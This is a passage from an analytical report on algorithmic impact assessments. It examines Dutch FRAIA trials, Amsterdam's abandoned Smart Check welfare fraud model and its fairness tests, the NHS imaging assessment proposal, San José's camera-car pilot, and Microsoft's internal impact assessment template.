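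The standard format takes five hours, usually spread over two or three days, plus half an hour each for preparation and evaluation. Straatman and colleagues recommend four to eight participants per session, which comes to between 20 and 40 hours of staff time for the discussion, not counting the work of gathering information beforehand. Actual groups ranged from three to 20 people. Some teams finished early, while others found five hours too short, especially if they still had important choices to make or needed to investigate the quality of their data. Outside suppliers also wanted to charge for their time. Even so, 40 hours is a modest amount of time for checking a system that may be used to judge thousands of people.

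None of the 15 organisations is reported to have changed or dropped its algorithm. In some cases the discussion raised ethical problems serious enough that the team had to take them back to the people responsible, but Straatman and colleagues don't describe what happened next. They were collecting feedback on the tool and didn't follow the algorithms afterwards, and in principle the university had no access to the completed forms. There may have been changes that nobody recorded. Officials found the conversation worthwhile, but the trials don't show whether it made anyone safer.

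The timing also made changes less likely, because almost all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already built or put to use, so the teams were largely checking past decisions. All the organisations had volunteered, and Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the feedback more favourable and kept the most controversial systems out. Several organisations had not decided what the assessment was for, who would receive it or whether it would feed into a decision, and an assessment that nobody has to act on will rarely stop a project an organisation has already paid for.

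### Can anyone rate a right?

Many lawyers would object to rating rights at all. A right is supposed to protect a person even when it is inconvenient for everybody else, and a label such as "medium" makes it easier for an organisation to treat a violation as an acceptable trade-off. The appeal judges in the Bridges case gave this view some support. They wrote that the exercise of balancing a person's rights against the public interest "is not a mathematical one; it is an exercise which calls for judgement". They also refused to multiply a slight effect on Bridges by the number of other people in the crowd, whereas Mantelero's method considers how many people a harm could reach.

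Yet the same judges called the effect on Bridges "negligible", which is a rating. Courts need some idea of how serious an interference is to decide whether it is proportionate. Mantelero's four-word scale puts such judgements in a fixed form, and an outsider can dispute a rating of "low" more easily than a page of reassuring prose.

The Bridges case shows that a low risk rating does not make a system lawful. An assessor who applied the four levels to AFR Locate could reasonably have rated the risk to private life as low, since the software kept most faces for only a moment. The police would still have broken the law, because their rules left officers too much discretion. A rating covers how much harm a system might do, but not whether the organisation has the legal authority to use it. Assessors should answer that legal question first and separately, so that nobody can use a low rating to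 excuse an unlawful system.

Defenders of rating reply that organisations ignore the rights they don't rate. The evidence from Mantelero and the EU agency shows that assessors neglect most rights, but not that a scale would fix this. A form that required a written answer about every relevant right might work as well. A scale does help an organisation decide which problem to fix first and compare the risk before and after a mitigation, but rating can also become routine. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which wrote a guide with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) that the temptation to reduce the FRIA to a simple checklist is "inherently dangerous".

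On balance the reply is stronger, as long as each right keeps its own rating and the assessor writes down the reasons. But Dutch participants said they needed expert help to judge how severely an algorithm affects a right, so two teams might well rate the same system differently. The Commission could easily test this during its trial of the draft form by asking two teams at each organisation to rate the same system independently. If one team chose "low" where the other chose "high", the written reasons would at least show where they disagreed.

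## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Risk ratings depend on a forecast of how a system will affect people, and Amsterdam's forecast was wrong even though the city took unusual care over it. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. It left out sensitive inputs, tested for bias, corrected the bias it found, asked outsiders to review the work and consulted people who lived on welfare. When the city tried the model on real applicants in 2023, the mistakes affected different groups from those in the earlier tests, and the city abandoned the model.

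Most of the public evidence comes from a joint investigation by three newsrooms in June 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces the MIT Technology Review article, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the technical work. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the reporters' tests themselves and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust those figures. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the differences were small.

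### Why the city wanted a fair model

An algorithm had played a part in the childcare benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch government. The public learned in 2019 that the national government had used it to build risk profiles of parents who claimed the benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty. Amsterdam had also used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

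When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and in some cases visit the home unannounced. The investigation may also delay payment. Caseworkers flagged about seven in every 100 people. More than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, so about three of those seven had given cause for an investigation.

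The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a problem in a larger share of them. It projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 residents a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. As Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains, people who receive too much benefit have to repay the excess, so officials saw early checks as protecting applicants as well as the budget.

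### The inputs and the model

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The designers excluded gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes, which can indicate a person's ethnic background.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds the contributions up. Any application that scored above 0.56 went on for further checks. An official can see which inputs raised a particular score, which helps someone who wants to dispute it. But each explanation concerns one applicant, so it doesn't show whether mistakes fall more heavily on one group.

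The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. If investigators had judged foreigners more harshly, the model would learn the same bias. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, makes the same point about historical data in general.

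### Four measures of fairness

To test for bias, the city had to decide what equal treatment meant. The table applies four common measures to the first version of the model, using Lighthouse's figures.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of all applicants does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | What share of its flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
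| False positive share | What share of all applicants does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of the applicants who need no investigation does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the false discovery rate, meaning that flags against them were more often mistaken. Which group the model appeared biased against therefore depended on the measure used.

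The city chose the false positive share. It reasoned that unwarranted investigations harm the people investigated, and that this burden should fall evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on efficiency.

That choice is defensible, but it means a model could pass the city's test and still treat innocent non-Dutch applicants worse. The table's figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as investigation-worthy. Suppose the city had reduced wrongful flags to 13.7% of all applicants in each group. Those flags would fall on the 53% of Dutch applicants and the 40% of non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, so an innocent Dutch applicant would have a 26% chance of being flagged and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 34% chance.

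Engineering can't remove this conflict. If one group's applications need investigating more often than another's, and the model flags anyone wrongly, the four measures can't all be equal across groups. Someone has to choose which measures to prioritize, and that is a political choice even if a data scientist makes it.

### Bias tests and reweighting

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Although nationality was not an input, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one.

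The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction from the model. They wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals among applicants who had warranted investigation, and did the reverse among applicants who had not. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared.

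As a side effect, the correction substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate. It also substantially widened the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city missed because its bias analysis didn't consider whether applicants had children. The city didn't try to correct the model's bias against men.

### Reviewers and welfare recipients

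The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in a public list of government algorithms, names several assessments the city carried out, including a DPIA and a FRAIA. In it, the city also forecast that Smart Check would judge applications better than an employee, cause fewer unnecessary investigations, and treat groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. One strength of these forecasts is that a trial could prove them wrong.

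Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the whole approach. He warned that reweighting could make the model fairer to migrants overall while leaving it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. Such biases are hard to find because smaller subgroups have fewer people to compare.

Amsterdam's Participation Council had already objected to the model. Its members, up to 15 in number, included benefit recipients, whom the model would score, and representatives of interest groups. *Slimme Check* (2024), a page on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with valuable input on the design. Officials presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021 but did not persuade it then or at two further meetings. In March 2022, before the analysts had found the bias against migrants, the council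 formally advised the city to stop.

According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the council raised three concerns. It considered variables such as year of birth discriminatory. It thought the city was processing too much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregular applications, which the council's letter put at around 3%. It also objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

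The city removed age and some other variables and took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly, but it continued with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. That may be true, but it doesn't address the argument about proportionality. The elected city council had even less influence at this stage, as its members first heard of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

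### What happened in the pilot

The pilot began in April 2023 according to the city, and in June according to Lighthouse. It lasted a few months and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check scored each one. An enforcement officer then checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second officer investigated if so, and a third employee decided on the benefit.

Accounts differ on whether staff also screened the applications independently. MIT Technology Review describes a human review of the same applications, whereas Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Most likely, staff checked the model's flags but nobody did a separate initial screening of all 1,600 applications. If so, any comparison between the model and caseworkers relies on how caseworkers had treated earlier applicants.

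In internal tests before the pilot, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the pilot, it led to more investigations, and a flagged application was hardly more likely than before to warrant one. At their rate of 7%, caseworkers would have flagged about 112 of 1,600 applications. Lighthouse reports that Smart Check flagged more but doesn't give the number in its written account.

The pattern of wrongful flags changed as well:

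| Who screened | Nationality flagged wrongly more often | Sex flagged wrongly more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The city's account is milder: according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance finding contradicts Lighthouse's, because more investigations with the same success rate mean more false positives. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on this point, since it published the data behind its analysis and can explain the extra false positives. More than half of the training cases had been investigation-worthy, so a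 model trained on them would tend to flag too many people among ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold above 0.56 could easily have fixed that.

The description of the bias results as "inconclusive" may well be right. Suppose Smart Check wrongly flagged 100 people, and equal numbers of men and women had applied. A 22% gap would then mean 55 women and 45 men. If the model treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time. With 400 wrongful flags, 220 of them against women, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in 20.

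The reversal is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the city never corrected for sex, and that gap reversed too. The 2023 applicants may have differed from those in 2021, or some of the change may have been chance. The pilot can't separate these explanations, so it is better evidence that the city had failed to show the model was fair than of exactly whom the model disadvantaged.

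### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. Earlier that month, de Zwart had formally recommended ending the project. De Koning's team had wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model, but the city had required certainty that Smart Check didn't discriminate, and the team could not provide it. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The council endorsed his decision the following April.

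The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It then went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than they hold officials. His complaint is fair with regard to the caseworkers, since the city promised a report on human bias and then postponed it several times. It is a weaker argument for keeping Smart Check, which was also biased and had offered no clear improvement.

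### The limited trial as part of the assessment

One can describe this as a success because the city set measurable goals, tried the model on a limited number of people, and had an official who could stop it and did so within months. The childcare algorithm, by contrast, contributed to false accusations for years. The Pulitzer Center quotes de Koning as saying the city wanted to "see if it was going to work", and the city accepted the result.

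But the applicants had not chosen to take part in that experiment. The model's mistakes sent some of them to investigators, even if the first officer dismissed some flags. The city had already used a safer method in 2022, when experts re-examined flagged applications with no consequences for anyone. It could have tested the corrected model the same way on new applications, while caseworkers screened them separately, before letting its flags affect anyone.

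The result also reflects poorly on the earlier reviews. Reviewers could have foreseen the excess of flags, though nobody could have worked out on paper that the bias would reverse. The city knew before the pilot that over half of its training cases were investigation-worthy and that caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A reviewer who compared those numbers should have questioned the threshold. Either the reviewers didn't notice, or their warning had no effect on the pilot.

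Assessments should include a trial, because documents can't show how a model will behave with new people. Amsterdam's experience also supports assessing pilots, as Canada does, rather than exempting them, as the US does, because applicants can face the same investigation whether or not the city calls the system a pilot.

Even a well-designed trial may be too short to detect bias. The city would need about 780 wrongful flags to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap in the earlier example, 55 women for every 45 men. If a model flagged 7% of applicants and half of those flags were wrong, that would take roughly 22,000 applications, about 14 times as many as in the pilot. A model that wrongly flags fewer people takes longer to test for bias. Another 12 months might therefore not have given Groot Wassink the certainty he wanted. A city planning such a trial should decide beforehand how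 large a gap it will tolerate and how many applications it needs to detect one.

### The objection to the purpose

The Participation Council thought the city shouldn't score all applicants to find a few irregular claims, an objection that better testing would not have resolved. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" they had opposed the pilot. She also said they had always considered the caseworkers' existing process discriminatory. De Zwart shared the council's objection to the system's purpose and suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

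In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' risk-profiling algorithms and urged public bodies to stop using them in the meantime, according to *Amnesty International*, van Trigt's (2026) article for a Dutch public administration magazine. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises a study that uses Smart Check as an example. The study found that even a hypothetical right of appeal increased benefit recipients' trust only slightly and didn't change their basic rejection of such systems.

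The city's purpose was defensible, though. A government has to check some claims, and a model that met the targets would have spared people both needless investigations and later debts. If Smart Check had worked, the argument that it was disproportionate would have been much harder to accept. Since it didn't, the council was right that the benefit didn't justify the intrusion, and de Zwart made the same point in his final advice.

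It is unclear whether Dutch law allows this kind of profiling. The GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on profiling if they significantly affect someone, unless legislation permits them. In December 2023, days after Amsterdam stopped, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could be such a decision if a bank relied on it heavily. The Dutch government's lawyers then advised that selecting people for extra checks probably counted too, and no Dutch statute permitted it. In October 2024 the national data protection authority took a more lenient view, provided agencies met five conditions, including meaningful human review and testing for discrimination. Çapkurt (2025), then vice-chair of Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission, disputes that advice in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* and argues that European human rights law demands more.

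Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role", and the removal of age from the inputs partly supports that. But while the city acted on objections that improved the model, it overrode the one that would have ended it. Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. If the figures had looked fair, he could have continued against the council's advice, since the council had no power to block the project.

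On 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the end of the pilot was announced, the mayor and aldermen proposed abolishing the Participation Council, and the city council agreed (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision may have been unrelated to Smart Check. Amsterdam now has an advisory council on the welfare law, with at most 12 seats, at least six of which go to clients or representatives of client organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, 2025).

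A seat on an advisory body still wouldn't have settled whether to build the model. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. Elected members could have voted on that in 2021, when they had the Participation Council's objections and most of the work was still to be done. Santa Clara County requires such a vote for surveillance technology, and a vote would be no less suitable for a welfare model.

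## Assessments made with the people affected

Amsterdam's welfare recipients could advise the city but not stop it. Two other schemes also involved outsiders before a system went into general use. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed an assessment for teams that wanted medical scans from the National Health Service (NHS), and a committee could refuse them the scans. In San José, California, Data & Society and the city's privacy office asked residents about cameras used to detect potholes, dumped rubbish and people living in vehicles, but the city didn't have to act on the answers.

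### A condition for using NHS scans

The NHS planned a National Medical Imaging Platform, a collection of scans that companies and universities could use to train and test AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2022), in *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare*, proposed that every team applying for the scans should first go through an AIA with seven steps:

1. The applicants complete a "reflexive exercise", a template in which they describe the system's purpose, the people it will affect, what could go wrong and what they would do about it.
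2. The platform's Data Access Committee decides which applications go further.
3. At a workshop, patients and members of the public question the applicants' scenarios of harm and benefit, and may add others.
4. The applicants work the results into their template.
5. The committee grants or refuses access, depending on the risks and on whether the mitigations are good enough.
6. The completed assessment goes on a public website.
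7. The team keeps revising it, including at reassessment triggers such as a major redevelopment of the model.

Suppose a company wants chest X-rays to train a program that tells emergency doctors which patients can go home. In its exercise, the company lists missed pneumonia as a danger. At the workshop, someone asks what happens to a patient who lives alone and can't easily come back. The company hadn't considered that the same mistake could be worse for some people than for others, so it adds a follow-up call the next day, and the committee then decides whether that is enough.

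Applicants would have to take this seriously because they couldn't use the scans without the committee's approval. The committee would be a forum in the full sense, able to demand an assessment, judge it and refuse access. Other proposals depended on legislation or independent assessors, but the NHS could impose this one because it held the data. The assessment would also come before the team had trained its model on the scans, when changes were still easy to make, whereas almost all the Dutch FRAIA trials came too late for that.

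The committee has limited power, though. The institute concedes that a refusal might only stop a project from using NHS data, and a company could look for scans elsewhere. Withdrawing the scans after a company has trained its model doesn't undo the training, so the committee would have much less influence over later revisions. The fourth step also lets applicants report the criticism of their own plan, so the committee would need its own record of the workshop to check what patients had said.

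It is unknown whether any of this works in practice. The NHS AI Lab, which was planning the imaging platform, agreed to a trial. Computer Weekly's *NHS England works with Ada Lovelace Institute to tackle AI bias* reported that the trial would cover the platform, then only a proposal, and an existing database of chest scans from Covid-19 patients. An undated NHS Transformation Directorate page describes the trial as under way, but no results appear to have been published. Even a short report on how many teams applied, what the workshops added and whether the committee refused anyone would be valuable. The institute itself had argued in *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022) that AIAs needed extensive trials before anyone wrote them into law.

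### San José's camera cars

In July 2023 San José's city council told staff to find out whether AI could help enforce the city's 72-hour parking limit. From that December a city car with half a dozen cameras drove through District 10, in the south of the city, and four companies ran their software on the footage. They looked for potholes, rubbish and vehicles with people living in them, and there were plans to look for tents too. Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?* reports that one company's software searched for clues such as litter, rows of parked recreational vehicles (RVs) or a coffee maker on a dashboard.

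The city gets thousands of calls a year about vehicles that look abandoned, and officials said they wanted to know which ones were homes so they could send outreach workers. Mayor Matt Mahan was blunter, saying the city needed to know where the lived-in vehicles were "so that we can manage them". The council had meanwhile agreed to develop new tow-away zones and a ban on RVs near schools, so a map of lived-in vehicles would be as useful for towing as for outreach.

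The City of San José had published rules for the footage in *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment*. Staff couldn't use the footage to identify individuals or investigate anyone's immigration status. Police couldn't monitor it actively but could request stored recordings. The authorised uses were detecting parking violations, abandoned vehicles, road damage, large items of waste and graffiti. Tents and lived-in vehicles weren't on that list, so even a resident who read the rules closely wouldn't have learned about the most contentious part of the pilot.

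Officials in the privacy office expected trouble and had already begun an AIA with Data & Society, as *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes. The assessment was meant to let community organisations respond before the city adopted the technology more widely. Many residents feared that the city would use the cameras to penalise people who lived in vehicles or tents instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know whether the purpose was enforcement, safety or support. They also talked about high rents, long waits for shelter and the lack of mental health care, which better software would not fix.

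The Guardian put the pilot on its front page while the assessment was still under way. The public reacted fiercely, and staff said they would reassess the project.

### What changed and what didn't

The city dropped the detection of encampments and graffiti. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes this to limited capacity and privacy concerns. Young and Kneese add that the city also moved away from detecting lived-in vehicles and towards road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

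The city's own account is less clear. In September 2025, the City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the cameras were trained to detect, though this may only describe the first phase. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects*, on the second phase's results, mentions only hazards such as potholes, illegal dumping and debris. The city probably did stop looking for lived-in vehicles, but it could easily have said so outright.

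Young and Kneese credit the newspaper more than the assessment, even though they had every reason to favor the assessment. The newspaper raised many of the same concerns as the residents had, and got a quicker response. A third possible cause is that the software didn't work. It identified potholes with 97% accuracy and RVs with 70%, but lived-in vehicles with only 12.5%. It also failed at the parking task the council had asked about, because it lost track of vehicles that moved slightly. A city loses very little by giving up a detector that bad. The San José case therefore doesn't show what would have happened if the software had worked and residents had still objected.

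The city extended the cameras to street sweepers in the second phase, and Fortune (2025) reported that parking enforcement vehicles would be next. There is no sign that the city has withdrawn the rule that lets police ask for stored footage. The rubbish detector, which was 88% accurate in the first phase, also remains, even though some people worried that it would mistake encampments for debris. Taking tents off the list of targets doesn't remove that danger and could increase it, since software that has never learned to recognise a tent may be more likely to report one as rubbish. The city might then send a crew to clear it.

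The city kept consulting, but mostly with different people. Lizzette Arias of US Ignite, a non-profit that supported the project, describes two webinars in February 2025 aimed at groups such as bicycle clubs, followed by a stall at a street festival and an online survey. Arias writes that the city gave more weight to bike lanes as a result, which seems to be a real change. She also presents the blurring of faces as a response to residents' privacy concerns, although the city had already promised it in its rules for the first phase. Survey respondents accepted the use of AI as long as humans oversaw it, but Arias also describes a future system in which nobody needs to verify what the AI "sees".

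| Question | NHS proposal | San José |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | The applicants, with a workshop of patients and the public | Data & Society and the privacy office, with community organisations |
| When? | Before access to the scans | During the pilot, before wider use |
| What counts as an impact? | Scenarios of harm and benefit, which the workshop can challenge | Whatever concerns residents raise |
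| Who sees the result? | Everyone, after the decision on access | Participants and officials at first; the public later |
| Who can stop the system? | The Data Access Committee, by refusing the scans | The city |

### What residents know

The usual argument for participation is that people who live with a problem know things about it that experts don't. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports on the San José pilot and two others, one on support for victims of gender-based violence in South Africa and one with a wellness company in San Francisco. Participants needed no technical knowledge to question whether the systems should exist. They raised risks that a technical audit would have missed, including the criminalisation of homelessness, fresh trauma for survivors of violence and dependence on wellness chatbots.

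This argument is right about technical audits. A perfect detector of lived-in vehicles would have been more dangerous to the people inside them than one that was usually wrong, yet it would have scored higher on an accuracy test. The argument is weaker as evidence that only the affected people could have foreseen the harm. A journalist saw the danger without holding a workshop, and so did the director of a homelessness charity, who told Governing that the pilot could "turbo charge" the removal of RVs. Any assessor who had read the council's plans for tow-away zones could have seen it too.

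A more ordinary but more persuasive example comes from San José. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes* describes Ala'a Kolkaila's first months as an economist in the mayor's office. She began with the city's records of service requests, then realised that they show where people complain, not where all the problems are. Residents told her about uneven sidewalks and overgrown vegetation, which she could not have learned about by studying the complaints more carefully. These conversations are widening the list of things the city might detect.

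### Judging effects instead of models

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, want evaluators to rely much more on what affected people know. They write for Eticas, an organisation that has evaluated AI in Latin America, Africa and Asia for about a decade. Their rule is to "evaluate impacts, not models". They think evaluators should look at what happened to the people a system scored, flagged or advised, because a model can pass every available test and still fail them. They would bring in communities and local experts as "ground truth", the standard against which an evaluator checks whether a system works.

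They support this with an audit of a child-welfare model in an unnamed Latin American country. The model scored 3.9 million children on how likely they were to enter a protection programme that separated them from their family, though it was supposed to score the risk that somebody was violating their rights. Its makers had tried five targets and chosen this one because the model predicted it best. Many mistreated children never enter such a programme, so the model pointed caseworkers towards children like those the agency already knew. Migrant children, many of whom had no national identity number, were probably missing from much of the data. Citizens were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk score.

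Local families and social workers could have told the designers about both problems before anyone built the model. They could not have found a third problem, which was that the model flagged only 73% of the children who were later separated, at the threshold that triggered alerts. Its makers had advertised a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children by risk. About three in every 1,000 children were separated, so among 100,000 children the model would miss roughly 80 of 300. Eticas discovered this because the institution that had paid for the system arranged broad access to its data. The case is a good argument for studying both models and their effects, rather than effects alone.

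Timing is a bigger difficulty, because a system that nobody has used yet has no effects to measure. Eticas has also assessed 13 systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, most of them at an early stage. It could recommend simple fixes to the data, such as balancing men and women better in the training data for a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda, but it couldn't yet observe how the tool affected farmers. Before deployment, residents can only forecast a system's effects, and like anyone else they can be wrong. Their fears are most useful when turned into predictions that a trial can check. San José could have promised to publish how many of the vehicles its cameras found were visited by an outreach worker and how many were towed. If more had been towed than visited, residents would have had evidence for their suspicion.

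### Who speaks, and who pays

People affected by the same system rarely agree about it. The magazine Governing interviewed Tami Rule, who had moved into an RV after a fire destroyed her apartment. She worried about strangers gawking at her belongings on film, but wouldn't have minded if the footage helped somebody understand what living in a camper was like. Students at a San José high school, who were also affected, urged the city to go ahead with its ban on RVs near schools, saying that homeless people had broken into buildings and left needles on lunch tables. Most of the residents whose concerns Young and Kneese describe worked on immigrant rights, while the city approached organisations for homeless people separately. Those organisations probably know the subject well, but an assessor who consults only them won't hear directly from people like Rule.

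Officials can also decide afterwards who counts as the community. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the official record of Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. The county described community engagement as a priority and held six meetings about the project, but the outside participants named in its process evaluation were mainly professionals, such as service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Researchers had documented objections from affected families in 2019, but no official document shows that the county considered or rejected them. Staff may have heard these objections informally, but an assessment should still list who took part and what they opposed, so that readers can see who is missing.

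Participation also takes more time and money than filling in a form. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), the product of 18 months of pilots, recommends two 90-minute sessions with each community organisation, the first to explain AI and the second to discuss the system. A city working with five organisations would hold ten sessions, or 15 hours of meetings, plus preparation. It should also budget for interpreters, childcare, food, gift cards for participants and a fee for each organisation. Without these payments, the sessions will attract mainly people with free evenings. The NHS proposal would have paid for workshops centrally, so that a small university team could afford one and no company could pay critics of its own choosing.

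Young and Kneese count the lost time as a benefit because it lets staff reflect and hear from people they wouldn't otherwise meet. That is a fair argument when a system could cause someone to lose their home. But residents mostly wanted the city to find potholes faster, and a long consultation would only delay repairs. A city could hold full sessions on the few targets that involve people and use a survey for the rest.

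### Consultation without a veto

Data & Society advises agencies to start involving the people affected while they are still defining the problem. San José's residents joined after the council had ordered a test of parking enforcement and the car had started filming. They could argue about what the cameras should look for, but it was late to ask whether the money would be better spent on rent support. Patients in the NHS workshop would have faced a similar limit, because each applicant would already have a product in mind. The toolkit can also be used at later stages, including for "crisis response" after a strong public reaction. A meeting at that point can still correct a misunderstanding, but officials will be tempted to treat every objection as a misunderstanding.

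City staff told Young and Kneese that a public assessment could have answered some of the Guardian's concerns before the story appeared. Publishing early would also help residents, because officials find it harder to ignore a public warning. Young and Kneese also suggest working with journalists, but admit that the city might then withdraw the cooperation assessors need to see a system at all.

The people affected can influence a decision without a workshop having a veto. A dozen participants can't claim to speak for a city of almost a million people, and some of their neighbours would vote the other way. Elected councillors have a better claim, although in San José they ordered the parking test. A more modest rule would require officials to answer each serious objection in writing before launch, and let an outside body delay the system if the answer was inadequate. AI Now's comment period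 was similar, and was backed by an oversight body or a court.

Where no law creates such a body, an organization that supplies something the project needs can take its place, as the NHS could with its scans. Galdon Clavell and Magaard suggest that funders could require independent evaluation and write publication into the contract before there are any findings to hide. They learned why this matters when the institutions that commissioned Eticas's child-welfare audit, delivered in March 2020, never released it. Eticas sells audits and would gain from the rule, but the reasoning is sound. San José's second phase had a $260,000 grant from the Toyota Mobility Foundation, and a funder in that position could hold back part of the money until the city had published residents' objections and its replies.

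## Assessments inside companies, and the state laws that require them

A company that assesses its own product usually has no access committee or city council to answer to, and outsiders rarely see the result. Microsoft is unusual in having published its form, the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), so outsiders can follow an internal assessment from start to finish. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) explains the form using an imaginary program that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds and administrators can schedule nurses' shifts.

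### How Microsoft's form works

The team first lists everything people might do with the system, however outlandish, then sorts the list. Intended uses are those the team designs and tests for, such as allocating beds. Unsupported uses are foreseeable ones the team hasn't designed for, such as an insurer refusing to pay for days beyond the predicted stay. Misuse includes a member of staff hacking the program to change the nurses' shifts.

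For each intended use, the team then lists the people affected, including some who never use the system, such as patients' families. The guide's imaginary team separates emergency patients from those with scheduled operations, because the program may predict less accurately for people who arrive without a medical history. It writes down benefits and harms for each group. A scheduled patient could arrange childcare around the predicted discharge date, but could also lose the bed too early if staff misread the prediction.

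In one of the guide's examples, a program learns from past records to predict how long patients will stay in hospital. Patients on low incomes may have left early because they couldn't afford to stay, so the program would predict short stays for similar patients, even very sick ones. Allegheny County's child-welfare tool had the same weakness.

The guide's treatment of accuracy is less careful. It says that differences in performance between demographic groups don't apply to the hospital program. But if predictions are worse for patients without a medical history, they will probably be worse for groups who see doctors less often, such as recent migrants. A team that copied the example might not test for this.

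The team lists the harms in a table, matches them to goals in Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard and suggests mitigations. The team and its reviewers then discuss any remaining harms. Unlike Canadian officials, the team does not add up points, and it never has to stop because of a total. At minimum, a manager on the project confirms that the form is complete, and the team gets every approval its organisation requires before it begins development. It must update the assessment every year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

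Some systems also go to a central department, the Office of Responsible AI. A team must report a system as a "Sensitive Use" if its use or misuse could do any of three things:

- affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, work or health care
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights

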